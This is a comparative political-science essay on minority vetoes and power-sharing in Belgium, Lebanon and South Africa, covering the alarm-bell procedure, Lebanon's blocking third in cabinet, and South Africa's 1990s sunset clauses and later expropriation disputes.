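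Dutch-speaking members outvoted the French speakers on the bill in a House committee in 2007. Four regional and community parliaments then suspended it in turn, using a separate procedure that lets such a parliament delay a federal bill for 60 days. The Flemish liberals left the government in April 2010 because the parties still had no agreement. On 29 April, after the cabinet had resigned, French speakers rang the alarm bell to stop the House from voting on the split. *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010) records that the House voted for a ban on face veils the same day. Parliament dissolved about a week later, before the cabinet had given an opinion, and the bill lapsed.

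### Why French speakers rarely ring it

Most bills that become law begin in the cabinet, where French-speaking ministers can object before parliament sees them. The alarm bell is useful mainly when the cabinet does not control a bill or has already broken down. Both conditions held in 2010, because individual members had proposed splitting the district and the government had resigned.

Using the alarm bell can also bring down the government. Ministers have 30 days to agree in public on a question they have probably already failed to settle in private, and the coalition may collapse if they fail again. Governing parties therefore have good reason to avoid the procedure, and the opposition often cannot gather enough signatures without the support of a governing party.

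Both Haymond and Kelleher put more weight on devolution. The communities now run education and culture, so the central parliament has far fewer chances to offend either group. The 1985 dispute supports this explanation, because universities passed to the communities in 1989 and a bill like the one on Limburg would no longer come before the federal parliament. But devolution cannot explain why nobody used the alarm bell between 1970 and 1985, when central government still ran most schools and universities. Agreement in the cabinet, and fear of losing it, are better explanations for that period.

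Haymond treats the low count as a sign that parties have not abused the procedure. That seems right, but the count understates how often language groups have blocked each other. It omits the four suspensions between 2007 and 2010 and the bills that ministers dropped after a colleague objected.

### 541 days without a new government

The election of 13 June 2010 made the N-VA, which wants an independent Flanders, the largest party. The French-speaking Socialists came first in the south. Belgium did not have a new government until 6 December 2011, 541 days later.

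A federal government needs only an ordinary majority in the House. But Flemish parties would not join one without a deal on the electoral district and a further transfer of powers, and the transfer required special-majority laws. The negotiators therefore needed the support of two thirds of parliament and a majority in each language group before they could agree on who would govern. Eight parties eventually reached a deal on the constitution, without the N-VA, and six of them formed the government.

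The outgoing ministers stayed on. They held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, sent aircraft to Libya with parliament's approval and passed a budget for 2011. Regional governments kept running schools and roads. The more serious problem was that a caretaker cabinet could not begin major reforms, which delayed them in the middle of the euro crisis. Borrowing costs rose sharply in November 2011. The rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Belgium on 25 November, and the parties agreed on the next budget the following day.

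Under the deal, parliament split the electoral district in 2012, as Flemish parties had wanted. French speakers received compensation, including a rule that let voters in six suburban municipalities keep voting for candidates in Brussels. The guarantees thus delayed the change and gave French speakers a say in its terms. The deal also moved child benefits and parts of health and employment policy to the regions and communities.

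The new prime minister, the French-speaking Socialist Elio Di Rupo, had the support of only 43 of the 88 Dutch-speaking members of the House. That is lawful at the federal level but would not have been enough in Brussels.

### Brussels after the 2024 election

A Brussels government must have a majority in each of the regional parliament's language groups, as Euronews' *Brussels government reaches coalition agreement after 600-day deadlock* (2026) explains. Of the 89 seats, 72 are for French speakers and 17 for Dutch speakers, so nine Dutch-speaking members can block the formation of a government.

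The MR, the Socialists and the centrist Les Engagés won 44 seats between them in the Brussels parliament in June 2024. Under an ordinary majority rule they would have needed one more vote, but they had to find partners with a majority in the Dutch-speaking group, whose 17 members came from eight parties. The Flemish liberals, now called Anders, insisted on including the N-VA, and the French-speaking Socialists refused to govern with it. Anders had two seats, but the nine needed for a majority of the group were hard to reach without them. Meanwhile, outgoing ministers ran the region on provisional monthly budgets.

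The deadlock ended in February 2026, when Anders dropped its condition, according to *Brussels, a love story*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. Seven parties then agreed on a coalition and a plan to balance the budget by 2029. Belga News Agency's *Brussels parties reach coalition agreement 613 days after elections* (2026) dates the deal to the evening of 12 February, and the ministers took office two days later.

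Boris Dilliès of the MR became minister-president, serving with two French-speaking and two Dutch-speaking ministers. The Brussels Times' *Brussels ministers elected by new Parliament* (2026) reports that 41 French-speaking and nine Dutch-speaking members signed the list of ministers. Nine was the minimum number of Dutch-speaking signatures, so even the Flemish Christian Democrats, with a single seat, could have kept the government from taking office by refusing to sign.

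The parties also disagreed about the budget and the N-VA's politics, so the language rule does not explain all 613 days. But it did prevent the easiest solution, in which the French-speaking parties would have recruited one willing member from outside and started governing. Dutch speakers have reason to keep the rule, because without it French speakers could choose which Dutch-speaking politicians sat in the cabinet, much as the federal rules allowed a single French-speaking party to fill half the national cabinet in 2014.

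### The current argument over state reform

Bart De Wever of the N-VA has been federal prime minister since February 2025. In September 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that Belgium would not solve its financial problems without another reform of the state, as The Brussels Times' *'Belgium will never get out of trouble'* (2026) reports. Earlier reforms had moved many powers to the regions and communities but left social security, the largest item of spending, with the federal government. De Wever also doubted whether the majorities needed for another reform could ever be found. In June he had expressed the same doubt about the two-thirds majority needed for reforms such as the planned abolition of the Senate.

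*Pourquoi la Wallonie ne veut pas d’une nouvelle réforme de l’État* (Gerlache, 2026) reports that Flemish calls for reform have found little support in Wallonia. The region has heavy debts and gains from a social security system that Flemish taxpayers help to fund. The special-majority rules therefore protect an arrangement that many French speakers want to keep, and Flemish parties would have to offer something in return to change it.

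Prime Minister De Wever's immediate problem cuts across the language groups. In the talks on the 2027 budget, two Flemish parties and the French-speaking Les Engagés wanted higher taxes on the wealthy, while the Flemish N-VA and the French-speaking MR opposed them, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian PM De Wever to offer resignation to King* (2026). The Brussels Times' *De Wever announces marathon budget talks in conclave* (2026) reports that De Wever told parliament on 3 December that the government would fall if the five coalition parties had no agreement by 1 January.

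## Lebanon: fixed shares of power and the blocking third

Lebanon recognises 18 religious communities, none of them close to a majority. Since independence their leaders have divided parliament, the cabinet and the top offices in fixed shares. Christians gained most, because their share of the population was falling while their share of the seats stayed the same. Shia Muslims, whose strongest party, Hezbollah, has its own armed force, later sought a different protection. They wanted enough ministers to block the cabinet's major decisions or bring it down, a share Lebanese politicians call the blocking third.

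### The bargain of 1943

The National Pact was an unwritten agreement reached in 1943, as Lebanon was breaking away from French rule, between Bechara el-Khoury, a member of the Maronite church, the country's largest, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni Muslim. Christian leaders would stop looking to France for protection, and Muslim leaders would stop seeking union with Syria. The president would be a Maronite and the prime minister a Sunni, and custom soon reserved the speakership of parliament for a Shia. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, counting the small Druze community as Muslim.

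The ratio relied on the 1932 census, the last Lebanon has held, which put Christians slightly above half of the population. Muslim families were larger and many Christians emigrated, so Muslims were probably a majority when civil war broke out in 1975. Parliament then had 54 Christian and 45 Muslim members. If Christians made up 40% of the population, a proportional division would have given them about 40 seats, so the pact gave them about 14 extra. They also held the presidency, and the president could choose and dismiss prime ministers.

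The same rule put the growing communities at a greater disadvantage each year. Small, regular concessions might have kept the peace, as in Powell's model, but the National Pact had no procedure for adjusting the shares, and Christian leaders resisted Muslim demands to change them. The civil war had other causes, above all the armed Palestinian groups based in Lebanon, but the fixed ratio was one of the main grievances.

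The communities also have their own laws on marriage and inheritance. The Lebanese scholar Antoine Messarra calls this a federalism of persons instead of regions. Bishara (2018), in *On the Development of the Concept of Consociational Democracy*, doubts that family law is the core of the system. If it were, he points out, a secular marriage law would be enough to end sectarian politics.

### Equal shares at Taif

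In October 1989 the surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in Taif, in Saudi Arabia, and agreed on terms for ending the war. Christians and Muslims would have equal numbers of seats, and most of the president's powers would pass to the cabinet as a whole. Parliament wrote these terms into the constitution in 1990. Of its 128 members today, 64 are Christian and 64 are Muslim. By common estimates, Christians are about a third of the population, so a proportional share would be around 43 seats.

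The Taif Agreement presented the shares as temporary. Article 95 of the constitution requires parliament to set up a national committee to plan the end of political sectarianism, but it sets no deadline, and parliament has never created the committee. In effect, only the people who benefit from the shares can start the process of ending them.

Fixed shares guaranteed Christians a set number of seats in parliament, but did not guarantee that Christian voters would choose who filled them. From 1990 to 2005, while Syria dominated Lebanon, election laws put many Christian seats in districts where Muslim voters decided the result. Most large Christian parties boycotted the first postwar election, in 1992, and other Christians won the seats.

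Taif also required the militias to hand their weapons to the state. Hezbollah was the only faction to keep its arsenal, on the grounds that Israel still occupied the south (al Kerdi, Waked and Bassam, 2026, *Anti-government protesters gather across Lebanon in 'day of rage' called by Hezbollah*).

### Eleven ministers out of thirty

The blocking third comes from two articles of the constitution. Under Article 65, the cabinet can meet only if two thirds of its members attend. It should decide by consensus or, if it cannot, by a majority of those present, but 14 major subjects need the votes of two thirds of all its members. These include war and peace, treaties, the budget, senior appointments and the election law. Under Article 69, a cabinet counts as having resigned once it loses more than a third of its original members.

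In a cabinet of 30, two thirds is 20, and the difference between ten ministers and eleven is large.

| Size of the bloc | Ministers left | If the bloc stays away | If it votes against a major decision | If it resigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | The cabinet can meet | It passes if the other 20 agree | The cabinet survives |
| 11 | 19 | The cabinet cannot meet | It fails | The cabinet falls |

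Eleven ministers can therefore stop ordinary business too, simply by staying at home. In a cabinet of 24 the corresponding number is nine.

Neither article mentions religion. By custom half the ministers are Christians, so in a cabinet of 30 a united Christian group has 15 and can block a major decision. The Shia usually have six ministers and need five allies from other communities. Hezbollah and Amal, the other main Shia party, found most of these allies in the Free Patriotic Movement of Michel Aoun, a Maronite former general. A Shia veto in the cabinet has thus depended on an alliance with Christians, whereas Küçük in Cyprus could use his veto alone.

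### From the resignations of 2006 to the Doha agreement

A truck bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in February 2005, and Syrian troops left Lebanon two months later under pressure from mass protests. The cabinet of Fouad Siniora, which took office that summer with 24 members, supported an international tribunal to try the killers. Hezbollah and Amal demanded a blocking third but did not get it, and in November 2006 all five Shia ministers resigned, followed by a Christian ally of the president.

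Six resignations were three short of the nine needed to bring down the cabinet. Gunmen killed another minister, Pierre Gemayel, later that month, which left the cabinet two departures from collapse. It went on governing and approved the tribunal. The departed ministers' allies argued that it had lost its legitimacy, because the constitution's preamble denies legitimacy to any authority that contradicts the "pact of communal coexistence". President Émile Lahoud agreed, as did Nabih Berri, the leader of Amal and speaker of parliament since 1992. Berri refused to convene parliament, so it could not ratify the tribunal. The speakership had given the Shia parties a veto that their cabinet seats did not, but the UN Security Council bypassed it in May 2007 by creating the tribunal through a resolution.

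Hezbollah's supporters camped in central Beirut for almost a year and a half. In early May 2008 the cabinet declared Hezbollah's private telephone network illegal and removed the head of airport security, who was close to the group. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, called this a declaration of war. Starting on 7 May, fighters from Hezbollah and its allies took over the mainly Sunni districts of west Beirut in about a day. The fighting killed dozens of people in west Beirut, the mountains and the north. The army did not intervene, and on 14 May the cabinet withdrew both decisions.

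A week later, in Doha, Qatar, the parties agreed on a cabinet of 30, with 16 ministers for the majority, 11 for the opposition and three for a new president. Even with the president's three, the majority would have only 19 votes for a major decision. IRIS, a French research institute, traces the blocking third to this agreement, although the threshold had been in the constitution since 1990. The agreement gave the opposition the eleventh seat it needed to block such decisions. In return, all sides promised not to resign from that cabinet or use weapons for political gain.

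### The cabinet's fall in January 2011

After the 2009 election Saad Hariri, the son of the murdered prime minister, formed a cabinet with 15 ministers from the majority, ten from the opposition and five named by President Michel Suleiman. The opposition was nominally one minister short of the eleven it needed to bring down the cabinet. By the end of 2010 the tribunal investigating the murder of Hariri's father was about to charge members of Hezbollah, and the opposition wanted Lebanon to stop cooperating with it. Hariri refused. On 12 January 2011 the ten opposition ministers resigned, along with one of Suleiman's five, a Shia. The cabinet fell because it had lost more than a third of its ministers.

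The resignations removed Hariri, the first time the blocking third had brought down a government. They had little effect on the tribunal, which was already beyond the cabinet's control. The prosecutor filed an indictment five days later, and the next prime minister, Najib Mikati, paid Lebanon's share of the tribunal's costs even though Hezbollah had supported his appointment.

### Empty presidencies

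A third of parliament can also block the election of a president. Article 49 requires two thirds of the votes in the first round and an absolute majority in later rounds. The article sets no quorum, but in practice parliament has required two thirds of its members, or 86 of 128, to attend every round. So 43 members can prevent an election by staying away.

This contributed to three long presidential vacancies, from November 2007 to May 2008, from May 2014 to October 2016 and from October 2022 to January 2025. During the second vacancy, Hezbollah and the Free Patriotic Movement stayed away until enough of their rivals agreed to elect Michel Aoun. In June 2023, Jihad Azour led Hezbollah's candidate by 59 votes to 51 in the first round. Members of Hezbollah and Amal then walked out before a second round could begin.

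The tactic requires no weapons, and Christian parties have used it too. Christians bear some of the harm, since the vacant presidency is reserved for them. The cabinet takes over the president's powers during the vacancy, so a party with a blocking third in the cabinet has less reason to fill the office quickly.

### What the weapons added

Hezbollah's opponents have long argued that its veto rested on its weapons and that the constitutional rules only disguised this. The events of 2008 are good evidence for their view. The Shia parties had spent a year and a half demanding eleven cabinet seats, or their equivalent, through resignations and a sit-in, and they obtained them two weeks after the fighting began. The threat of force remained after the fighting ended. When Hezbollah's men gathered in the streets of Beirut in January 2011, without visible weapons, many Lebanese took it as a warning.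 Within days the Druze leader Walid Jumblatt switched sides, which gave Mikati his majority.

Hezbollah's long campaign for a blocking third suggests that its weapons were not enough. The seats allowed it to stop a decision without a street battle and to share the responsibility with Christian allies. A blocking third also stops the cabinet from making a decision, whereas an armed group can make a decision too dangerous to enforce after the cabinet has made it.

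Before the 2024 war, Hezbollah had enough power to impose its will or disrupt the government, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Israel weakened it during the war by killing Nasrallah and much of its command, and a ceasefire followed in November. In January 2025 parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun (no relation to Michel Aoun), as president, and he appointed the judge Nawaf Salam as prime minister.

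A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged the two men to refuse Hezbollah and Amal a blocking third, and the two men did so. L'Orient Today's *After two years of caretaker governance and three weeks of negotiations* (2025) reports that the last dispute was over the fifth Shia post. The two parties got four of the 24 ministers, and Amal approved the fifth Shia minister, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A blocking third takes nine ministers, so even all five would leave the parties four short. Amal kept the finance ministry, which must sign most spending decrees, so it can still hold up some government business.

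### Disarmament decisions without a veto

On 5 August 2025 the cabinet told the army to plan for a state monopoly on weapons by the end of the year. Two days later it took up an American proposal for disarming Hezbollah. The Shia ministers present walked out, and the others approved the proposal's objectives. L'Orient Today's *Cabinet adopts 'objectives' laid out in US proposal for Hezbollah disarmament* (2025) reports that the information minister denied that this violated the National Pact.

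In September all five Shia ministers left a session on the army's plan. *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026) reports that one of Hezbollah's ministers argued that any decision made without them would be void. The argument was the same as in 2006, but it had less effect. The 19 remaining ministers were enough to meet and to pass even a major decision, and President Joseph Aoun supported the decisions, whereas the president in 2006 had sided with the ministers who left.

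The Shia parties, Hezbollah and Amal, split in March 2026. Hezbollah fired on Israel after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and Israel responded with heavy bombing. On 2 March the cabinet voted 22 to two to ban Hezbollah's military and security activities. Amal's ministers voted for the ban (Abou Haidar, 2026, *Lebanon ministers approve ban on Hezbollah’s military role, sparking cabinet debate*).

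According to Cruise, every major decision passed over Hezbollah's objections, and the group kept its weapons through all of them. The army has fewer than 80,000 personnel, who earn about 30% of what they did before the 2019 financial collapse. Analysts disagree on whether it would obey an order to confront Hezbollah. In January 2026, the army declared the area south of the Litani river, near the Israeli border, under state control, but Hezbollah refused to cooperate further north.

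The decisions still had some effect. Hezbollah had moved weapons freely through parts of the country for decades, but this changed with the March ban, according to Naharnet's *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council* (2026). On 5 October, a truck carrying about half a tonne of explosives was stopped at a checkpoint east of Beirut, and Hezbollah admitted the explosives were its own.

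The handling of that case shows how much blocking power remains. Some ministers wanted to send it to the Judicial Council, a state-security court whose verdicts cannot be appealed. On 22 October the cabinet postponed the decision. According to Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026), Berri had reportedly advised against it to avoid a confrontation with Hezbollah, and the Shia parties' ministers had attended only after receiving guarantees against a surprise vote. The cabinet referred the case anyway on 1 December, so fear of Hezbollah had acted as a suspensive veto, delaying the referral by about six weeks.

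Hezbollah's two ministers walked out on 1 December, while Amal's objected but stayed. Berri then said conditions in Lebanon and the region had changed and his ministers would not leave the government, according to Naharnet's *Berri rejects street escalation, vows Amal ministers will not quit* (2026). Libnanews' *Dahr el-Baïdar* (2026) cautions that a disagreement over tactics does not prove a break between the two parties. Even if the parties' four ministers all resigned, 20 would remain and the cabinet would survive.

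These events don't show the effect of the constitutional rules alone, because Israeli attacks and American and Saudi pressure weakened Hezbollah at the same time. But they suggest why Hezbollah will not disarm voluntarily. Cruise reports that its leader, Naim Qassem, has described giving up its weapons as annihilation, and Israel still holds about 6% of Lebanon's territory. If Hezbollah disarmed, its two cabinet seats would not let it block the government's next decisions.

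On 5 December Salam refused Qassem's demand that the cabinet withdraw the March ban, according to Libnanews' *Face au Hezbollah, Nawaf Salam refuse de lever l’interdiction* (2026). The next day, the sixth of the unrest, protesters blocked the road to Beirut airport with trucks and burning tyres. The government told Agence France-Presse that more than 80 soldiers and members of the security forces had been injured by then (*Hezbollah supporters block Beirut airport road as protests flare*, Al-Monitor, 2026). In 2008 the cabinet gave way a week after Hezbollah sent fighters into west Beirut, but this time Hezbollah had sent protesters and the cabinet had not reversed its decision.

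## South Africa: temporary guarantees to the outgoing white minority

In 1994 South Africa's white minority, about 13% of the population, gave up control of the government, which it had held since the country was founded in 1910. The National Party, which had governed since 1948 and built apartheid, or legally enforced racial separation, first wanted a permanent veto in return, but settled for guarantees that would expire within five years and a list of principles that the next constitution had to respect. It then left the government almost three years early. White South Africans lost their guaranteed share of executive power but kept their property, which the courts continued to protect.

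### The fight over percentages

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released Nelson Mandela. The National Party knew it would lose an election in which everyone could vote. In 1991 it proposed a collective presidency, in which the leaders of the largest parties would have to agree, and an upper house that gave smaller parties far more than a proportional share of seats. Formal talks, known as Codesa, began that December. The National Party also wanted a minority veto inside the interim government, according to South African History Online's *CODESA negotiations*. The ANC refused, saying that small parties could have their say through ordinary cabinet decisions.

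The National Party and the ANC both accepted that an elected assembly would write the final constitution, but they disagreed about the majority it would need. The Christian Science Monitor's *In S. Africa* reports that the National Party started at 80% and came down to 75%, while the ANC started at two thirds. By May 1992 the ANC had moved to 70%. National Party officials said they could accept that figure only with a senate that gave their party more than its proportional share. According to the Monitor's *S. Africa Reform Talks Stumble on Constitution*, either arrangement would have let the party block clauses it disliked.

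After the 1994 election, the assembly that wrote the constitution had 490 members. The ANC held 312 seats, the National Party 99 and Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party, 48.

| Majority required | Votes needed | Members needed to block | Who could have blocked the ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, the National Party's first demand | 392 | 99 | The National Party alone |
| 75%, its later demand | 368 | 123 | The National Party with Inkatha |
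| 70%, the ANC's offer | 343 | 148 | Those two parties would have been one member short |
| Two thirds, the rule finally adopted | 327 | 164 | Those two parties with at least two smaller ones |

The National Party gave up a veto it could have used alone when it lowered the threshold it sought from 80% to 75%, though it presumably expected to win more than the 20% of the vote it got. The remaining five points decided whether it could block with one ally or needed several.

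The ANC also wanted a referendum, decided by simple majority, if the assembly had not agreed on a text within six months. A blocking minority could then only have delayed the ANC, whatever percentage the assembly needed to approve a text. The referendum proposal was probably a bigger obstacle for de Klerk than the gap between a 70% and a 75% threshold.

The talks stalled in mid-May. Later that month the ANC withdrew its offer and turned to strikes and demonstrations. On 17 June attackers from a hostel that housed Inkatha supporters killed about 45 people in the township of Boipatong. Mandela accused the government of complicity and broke off negotiations.

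### Slovo's sunset clauses

Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party, the ANC's closest ally, suggested the way out of the deadlock. In *Negotiations*, an article for the party's journal, Slovo (1992) proposed compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years after the new constitution took effect. Civil servants would keep their jobs or receive compensation, and members of the security forces could get amnesty. He ruled out a permanent minority veto and permanent power-sharing.

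He told The Independent that neither side had won the struggle for power, so neither could expect the other to surrender at the negotiating table. He judged concessions by whether they would permanently block progress towards majority rule. On that basis, he could accept a cabinet seat for de Klerk until the end of the decade but not a veto without an end date.

The ANC also had a practical reason for the guarantees, since it had no civil service of its own ready to take over. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* explains that Slovo thought a new government would do better to work with the old, mostly Afrikaner officials than to risk their sabotage.

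Many in the ANC were furious. Pallo Jordan, one of its leaders, wrote that the movement would be "building its own funeral pyre" if it accepted such terms for the civil service, police and army, according to Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*. He expected the old security forces to take leniency as encouragement. The ANC's executive still adopted most of Slovo's plan in November 1992.

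Slovo openly said that elections would completely change the balance of forces, which should worry a party expecting to decline. The temporary guarantee still had some value because the National Party would be in government while the permanent rules were being written. Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, also began with temporary terms and a planned renegotiation.

### Seats without a veto

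South Africa's 1993 interim constitution entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats (5%) in the National Assembly to a proportional share of up to 27 ministries. A party with at least 80 seats (20%) could name a deputy president.

The formula for allocating ministries divided the participating parties' combined seats by the number of ministries plus one. In 1994 the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and Inkatha 43, for a total of 377. Dividing by 28 gives a quota of 13.46 seats per ministry. Each full quota entitled a party to one ministry, so the ANC was due 18, the National Party six and Inkatha three, which filled all 27 posts.

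The National Party won 82 seats, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. As the second-largest party, it could have named one even if only the ANC had reached 80. De Klerk took the post, alongside Thabo Mbeki of the ANC.

As president, Mandela decided which ministries each party received, but if he and a party leader disagreed about who should fill a post, the leader's choice prevailed. The cabinet had to work in a "consensus-seeking spirit" but also with regard to "the need for effective government", and no clause let a minority stop a decision. De Klerk had wanted a special majority for major cabinet decisions but gave up the demand in the last days of the talks, in November 1993. A two-thirds rule would not have helped him much, because the cabinet had 30 members, counting the president and both deputies, and exactly 20 were from the ANC. The National Party and Inkatha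 together would have been one vote short of blocking a decision, as the ten Lebanese opposition ministers were in 2009.

These arrangements were to last until 30 April 1999. The interim constitution also kept existing public servants in their jobs and protected their pensions. It came closest to a minority veto in local government, where a council needed two thirds of its members to pass a budget. Formerly white, Coloured and Indian areas were to have at least half of the ward seats in the first local elections, whatever their population.

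### Principles that an elected assembly could not change

The negotiators in 1993 also disagreed about who had the right to write the constitution. The ANC insisted that only an elected body could do it, and the government would not hand over power without a say in the result. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) describes the compromise. The unelected negotiators agreed on 34 principles, an elected assembly then wrote the text, and a new court had to certify that the text complied with the principles before it could take effect.

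The principles required, among other things, an independent judiciary, entrenched rights, special majorities for amendments, and provincial powers not substantially weaker than those in the interim constitution. Nobody could amend them, even by a unanimous vote. One fifth of the assembly (98 members) could also ask the court for an opinion on a draft, and the National Party had enough seats to do this alone.

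The two-thirds rule for adopting the constitution gave the ANC's opponents something like a suspensive veto, which could delay the ANC for a year or two but probably not stop it. If a draft won only a simple majority, it would go to a panel of experts and then, if there was still no agreement, to a referendum, where it needed 60%. If that failed, there would be an election, and the new assembly could adopt a constitution with 60% of its members. The ANC had 63% of the national vote and nearly 64% of the assembly, so it could probably have met either 60% threshold. The 34 principles, by contrast, would have bound the ANC even if it had won every seat.

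The assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996 with about 86% of its members in favour. Five political parties and 84 private parties objected to certification. After nine days of hearings, the court refused on 6 September to certify the text. It found, among other faults, that

- the provinces had substantially less power than before;
- the rules for amending the constitution, and the bill of rights in particular, were too weak;
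- individual employers had no right to bargain collectively;
- the public service commission and some official watchdogs lacked enough independence.

The assembly changed the text and passed it again on 11 October. The judges heard further argument in November and certified it on 4 December, as the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) records.

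The Constitutional Court's first refusal to certify the constitution is good evidence that the arrangement worked. An overwhelming elected majority had approved the text, yet it made the required revisions within five weeks, although the court could not have forced it to. But the majority gave up fairly little by complying. The judges thought the faults were easy to repair, and none of the changes threatened the ANC's hold on national government. The judges also rejected the complaint that the text protected property too weakly. The constitutional principles set only a minimum, and much of what the National Party wanted went beyond it.

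The Heritage Portal notes that it was odd for an unelected court to judge an elected assembly's work against principles agreed by unelected negotiators. This resembles the complaint against Cyprus's basic articles, but South Africans had negotiated the principles themselves, and the elected assembly could decide everything the principles left open. The principles were also temporary in a sense, because nobody could challenge the text's compliance with them once the court had certified it, and they did not restrict later amendments. Amendments follow the constitution's own rules, which require the support of two thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces in the upper house to change the bill of rights.

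### Why the National Party left

On 9 May 1996, the day after it voted for the new constitution, the National Party announced that it would leave the government at the end of June. De Klerk said one reason was that the constitution did not provide for power-sharing after 1999. He also said the country needed a strong opposition and that his party's influence in cabinet was shrinking.

The last complaint was accurate. The ANC could outvote the party's ministers, but the party still shared public responsibility for what the cabinet did. Once the constitution was finished, the party had also lost its main reason for being in the cabinet. It hoped to recover in opposition, but its vote fell from 20% in 1994 to 7% in 1999, and it dissolved in 2005. Most of its white voters went to the party that became the Democratic Alliance (DA).

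The National Party's departure did not bring down the government. A Lebanese cabinet falls if more than a third of its ministers resign, but South Africa's interim constitution only required the ministries to be shared out again among the remaining parties. Inkatha stayed, but if every partner had left, Mandela could have filled all the posts as he liked.

### What protected white South Africans afterwards

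White people owned most firms and received roughly half of household income in the early 1990s, and businesses and skilled workers could still leave or stop investing. Mandela kept de Klerk's finance minister for several months and his central bank governor for years, partly to reassure lenders. When the currency lost about a fifth of its value in 1996, the government adopted a cautious economic programme that disappointed many of its supporters. The protection that came from being able to leave or stop investing did not depend on the sunset date, but it helped people with capital or scarce skills much more than it helped white workers such as railway clerks.

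The old officials' expertise mattered most in the first years. From 1996 the government paid many of them to leave, and it trained and promoted others to replace them.

The most durable legal protection is section 25 of the constitution, the property clause. The state may expropriate property only under a general law, for a public purpose or in the public interest, and subject to compensation. The public interest includes land reform. The owner must agree to the amount of compensation, or a court must decide or approve it. The amount must be "just and equitable". Market value is only one of several considerations, which also include how the owner acquired the property and why the state is taking it.

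Courts still enforce these limits against the state. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld an order setting aside a city's attempt to expropriate part of a farm near Bronkhorstspruit (*City of Tshwane Metropolitan Municipality and Another v Summer Season Trading 63*, 2026). In another 2026 case, involving the national roads agency, the Supreme Court of Appeal (2026) confirmed that judges first calculate compensation based on market value and then ask whether the result is just and equitable.

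### The failed amendment and the Expropriation Act

In December 2017 the ANC resolved to make expropriation without compensation possible. Its constitutional amendment would have allowed a court to set compensation at zero when the state took land for land reform. On 7 December 2021 the National Assembly voted 204 to 145 in favour, 63 votes short of the 267 required.

White voters did not have the numbers to defeat the expropriation bill. The DA and the Freedom Front Plus, a smaller party with mainly Afrikaner support, held 94 seats but needed 134 to block it. The ANC, with 230 seats, and the Economic Freedom Fighters, a party to its left with 44, could have passed it together. But the Economic Freedom Fighters wanted the state to hold all land, and they voted against the bill because they considered it too weak. The supermajority rule protected landowners because the two parties that wanted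 expropriation could not agree on how far to go.

The ANC then used ordinary legislation. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa announced that he had signed a new expropriation law. Under South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024), it "may be just and equitable for nil compensation to be paid" when the state takes land in the public interest. The listed examples are narrow:

- land that the owner does not use and holds mainly in the hope that its price will rise;
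- land that a public body received for nothing and does not need;
- land that the owner has abandoned;
- land worth no more than the state has already invested in it.

The list is not complete, however, and a court could find that nil compensation was fair in other cases too.

The Afrikaner lobby group AfriForum, the Institute of Race Relations and the DA challenged the Expropriation Act before three judges in Cape Town in August 2026. AfriForum argued that section 25 of the constitution has no category of expropriation without compensation (Nemakonde, 2026, *Expropriation Act case*). The argument is serious because the clause makes expropriation "subject to compensation", and it is odd to call a payment of nothing compensation. The state's lawyers warned against reading the constitution with a dictionary (Nemakonde, 2026, *Expropriation Act*). In their view, the test is whether the amount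 is just and equitable, and in rare cases it may be zero. The president's lawyers also suggested that the court could remove faulty wording instead of striking down the whole Act (eNCA, 2026, *Ramaphosa's lawyers suggest word changes from Expropriation Act*).

If the state wins, the ANC will have obtained with a simple majority much of what it failed to obtain when it needed two thirds. ANC leaders can reply that they always said the amendment would only make explicit what section 25 already allowed. Owners would still have the right to have a court decide each case, even if the state wins. The government had not brought the Act into force by June 2026, according to Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*, so nobody had yet lost land under it.

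### Did the settlement preserve inequality?

Critics on the left say the ANC took over the government without changing who owned the economy. Under laws of 1913 and 1936, black South Africans could own land in only about 13% of the country. In 2017 a government audit found that white people still owned 72% of the farmland owned by individuals. The government had promised in 1994 to redistribute 30% of white-owned farmland within five years but fell far short. The critics argue that a clause requiring the state to pay for land taken under racist laws gives legal protection to an injustice.

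Defenders reply that the same clause instructs the state to reform land ownership. It entitles people who lost land because of racist laws after 19 June 1913 to its return or other redress. Gumede, Hall and Subramany, in *What South Africa's Constitutional Court ruling on the Tafelberg property means*, describe a recent case in which the court held a province and a city to the duty to provide fair access to land, after the province had declared a building in a wealthy part of Cape Town surplus and agreed to sell it. An editorial in The Citizen, *Court becomes last line of defence* (2026), blames successive ANC governments for ignoring land until others forced the issue. In 2017, a panel under the former president Kgalema Motlanthe reached a similar conclusion, finding that corruption, weak administration and tiny budgets had held back land reform more than the cost of compensation had.

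That reply is persuasive about the pace of reform, since governments rarely tested how little section 25 would let them pay. But price matters somewhat. The Association for Rural Advancement, which supports the Expropriation Act in court, says inflated costs are one reason for the slow progress, according to the Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge* (2026). As a minority negotiating over its losses would naturally want, the settlement also protected existing owners at once, while redress depended on laws, money and officials that later governments had to supply.

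### The coalition of 2024

The ANC lost its majority in the election of May 2024, winning 159 of the 400 seats. It formed a coalition with the DA, which had 87, and several smaller parties, and called it a Government of National Unity, the name used in 1994. In 1994 the constitution required the ANC to share the cabinet despite its large majority, but in 2024 no law gave any party a ministry, and the ANC shared power because it needed the other parties' votes.

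The coalition partners wrote down a stronger rule than the one from 1993. According to Politicsweb's *Decisions will be taken on principle of sufficient consensus* (2024), they decide by consensus or, if that fails, by "sufficient consensus", which requires the agreement of coalition parties holding 60% of the seats in the National Assembly. The phrase dates from the talks of the early 1990s, when in practice it meant that the ANC and the National Party agreed.

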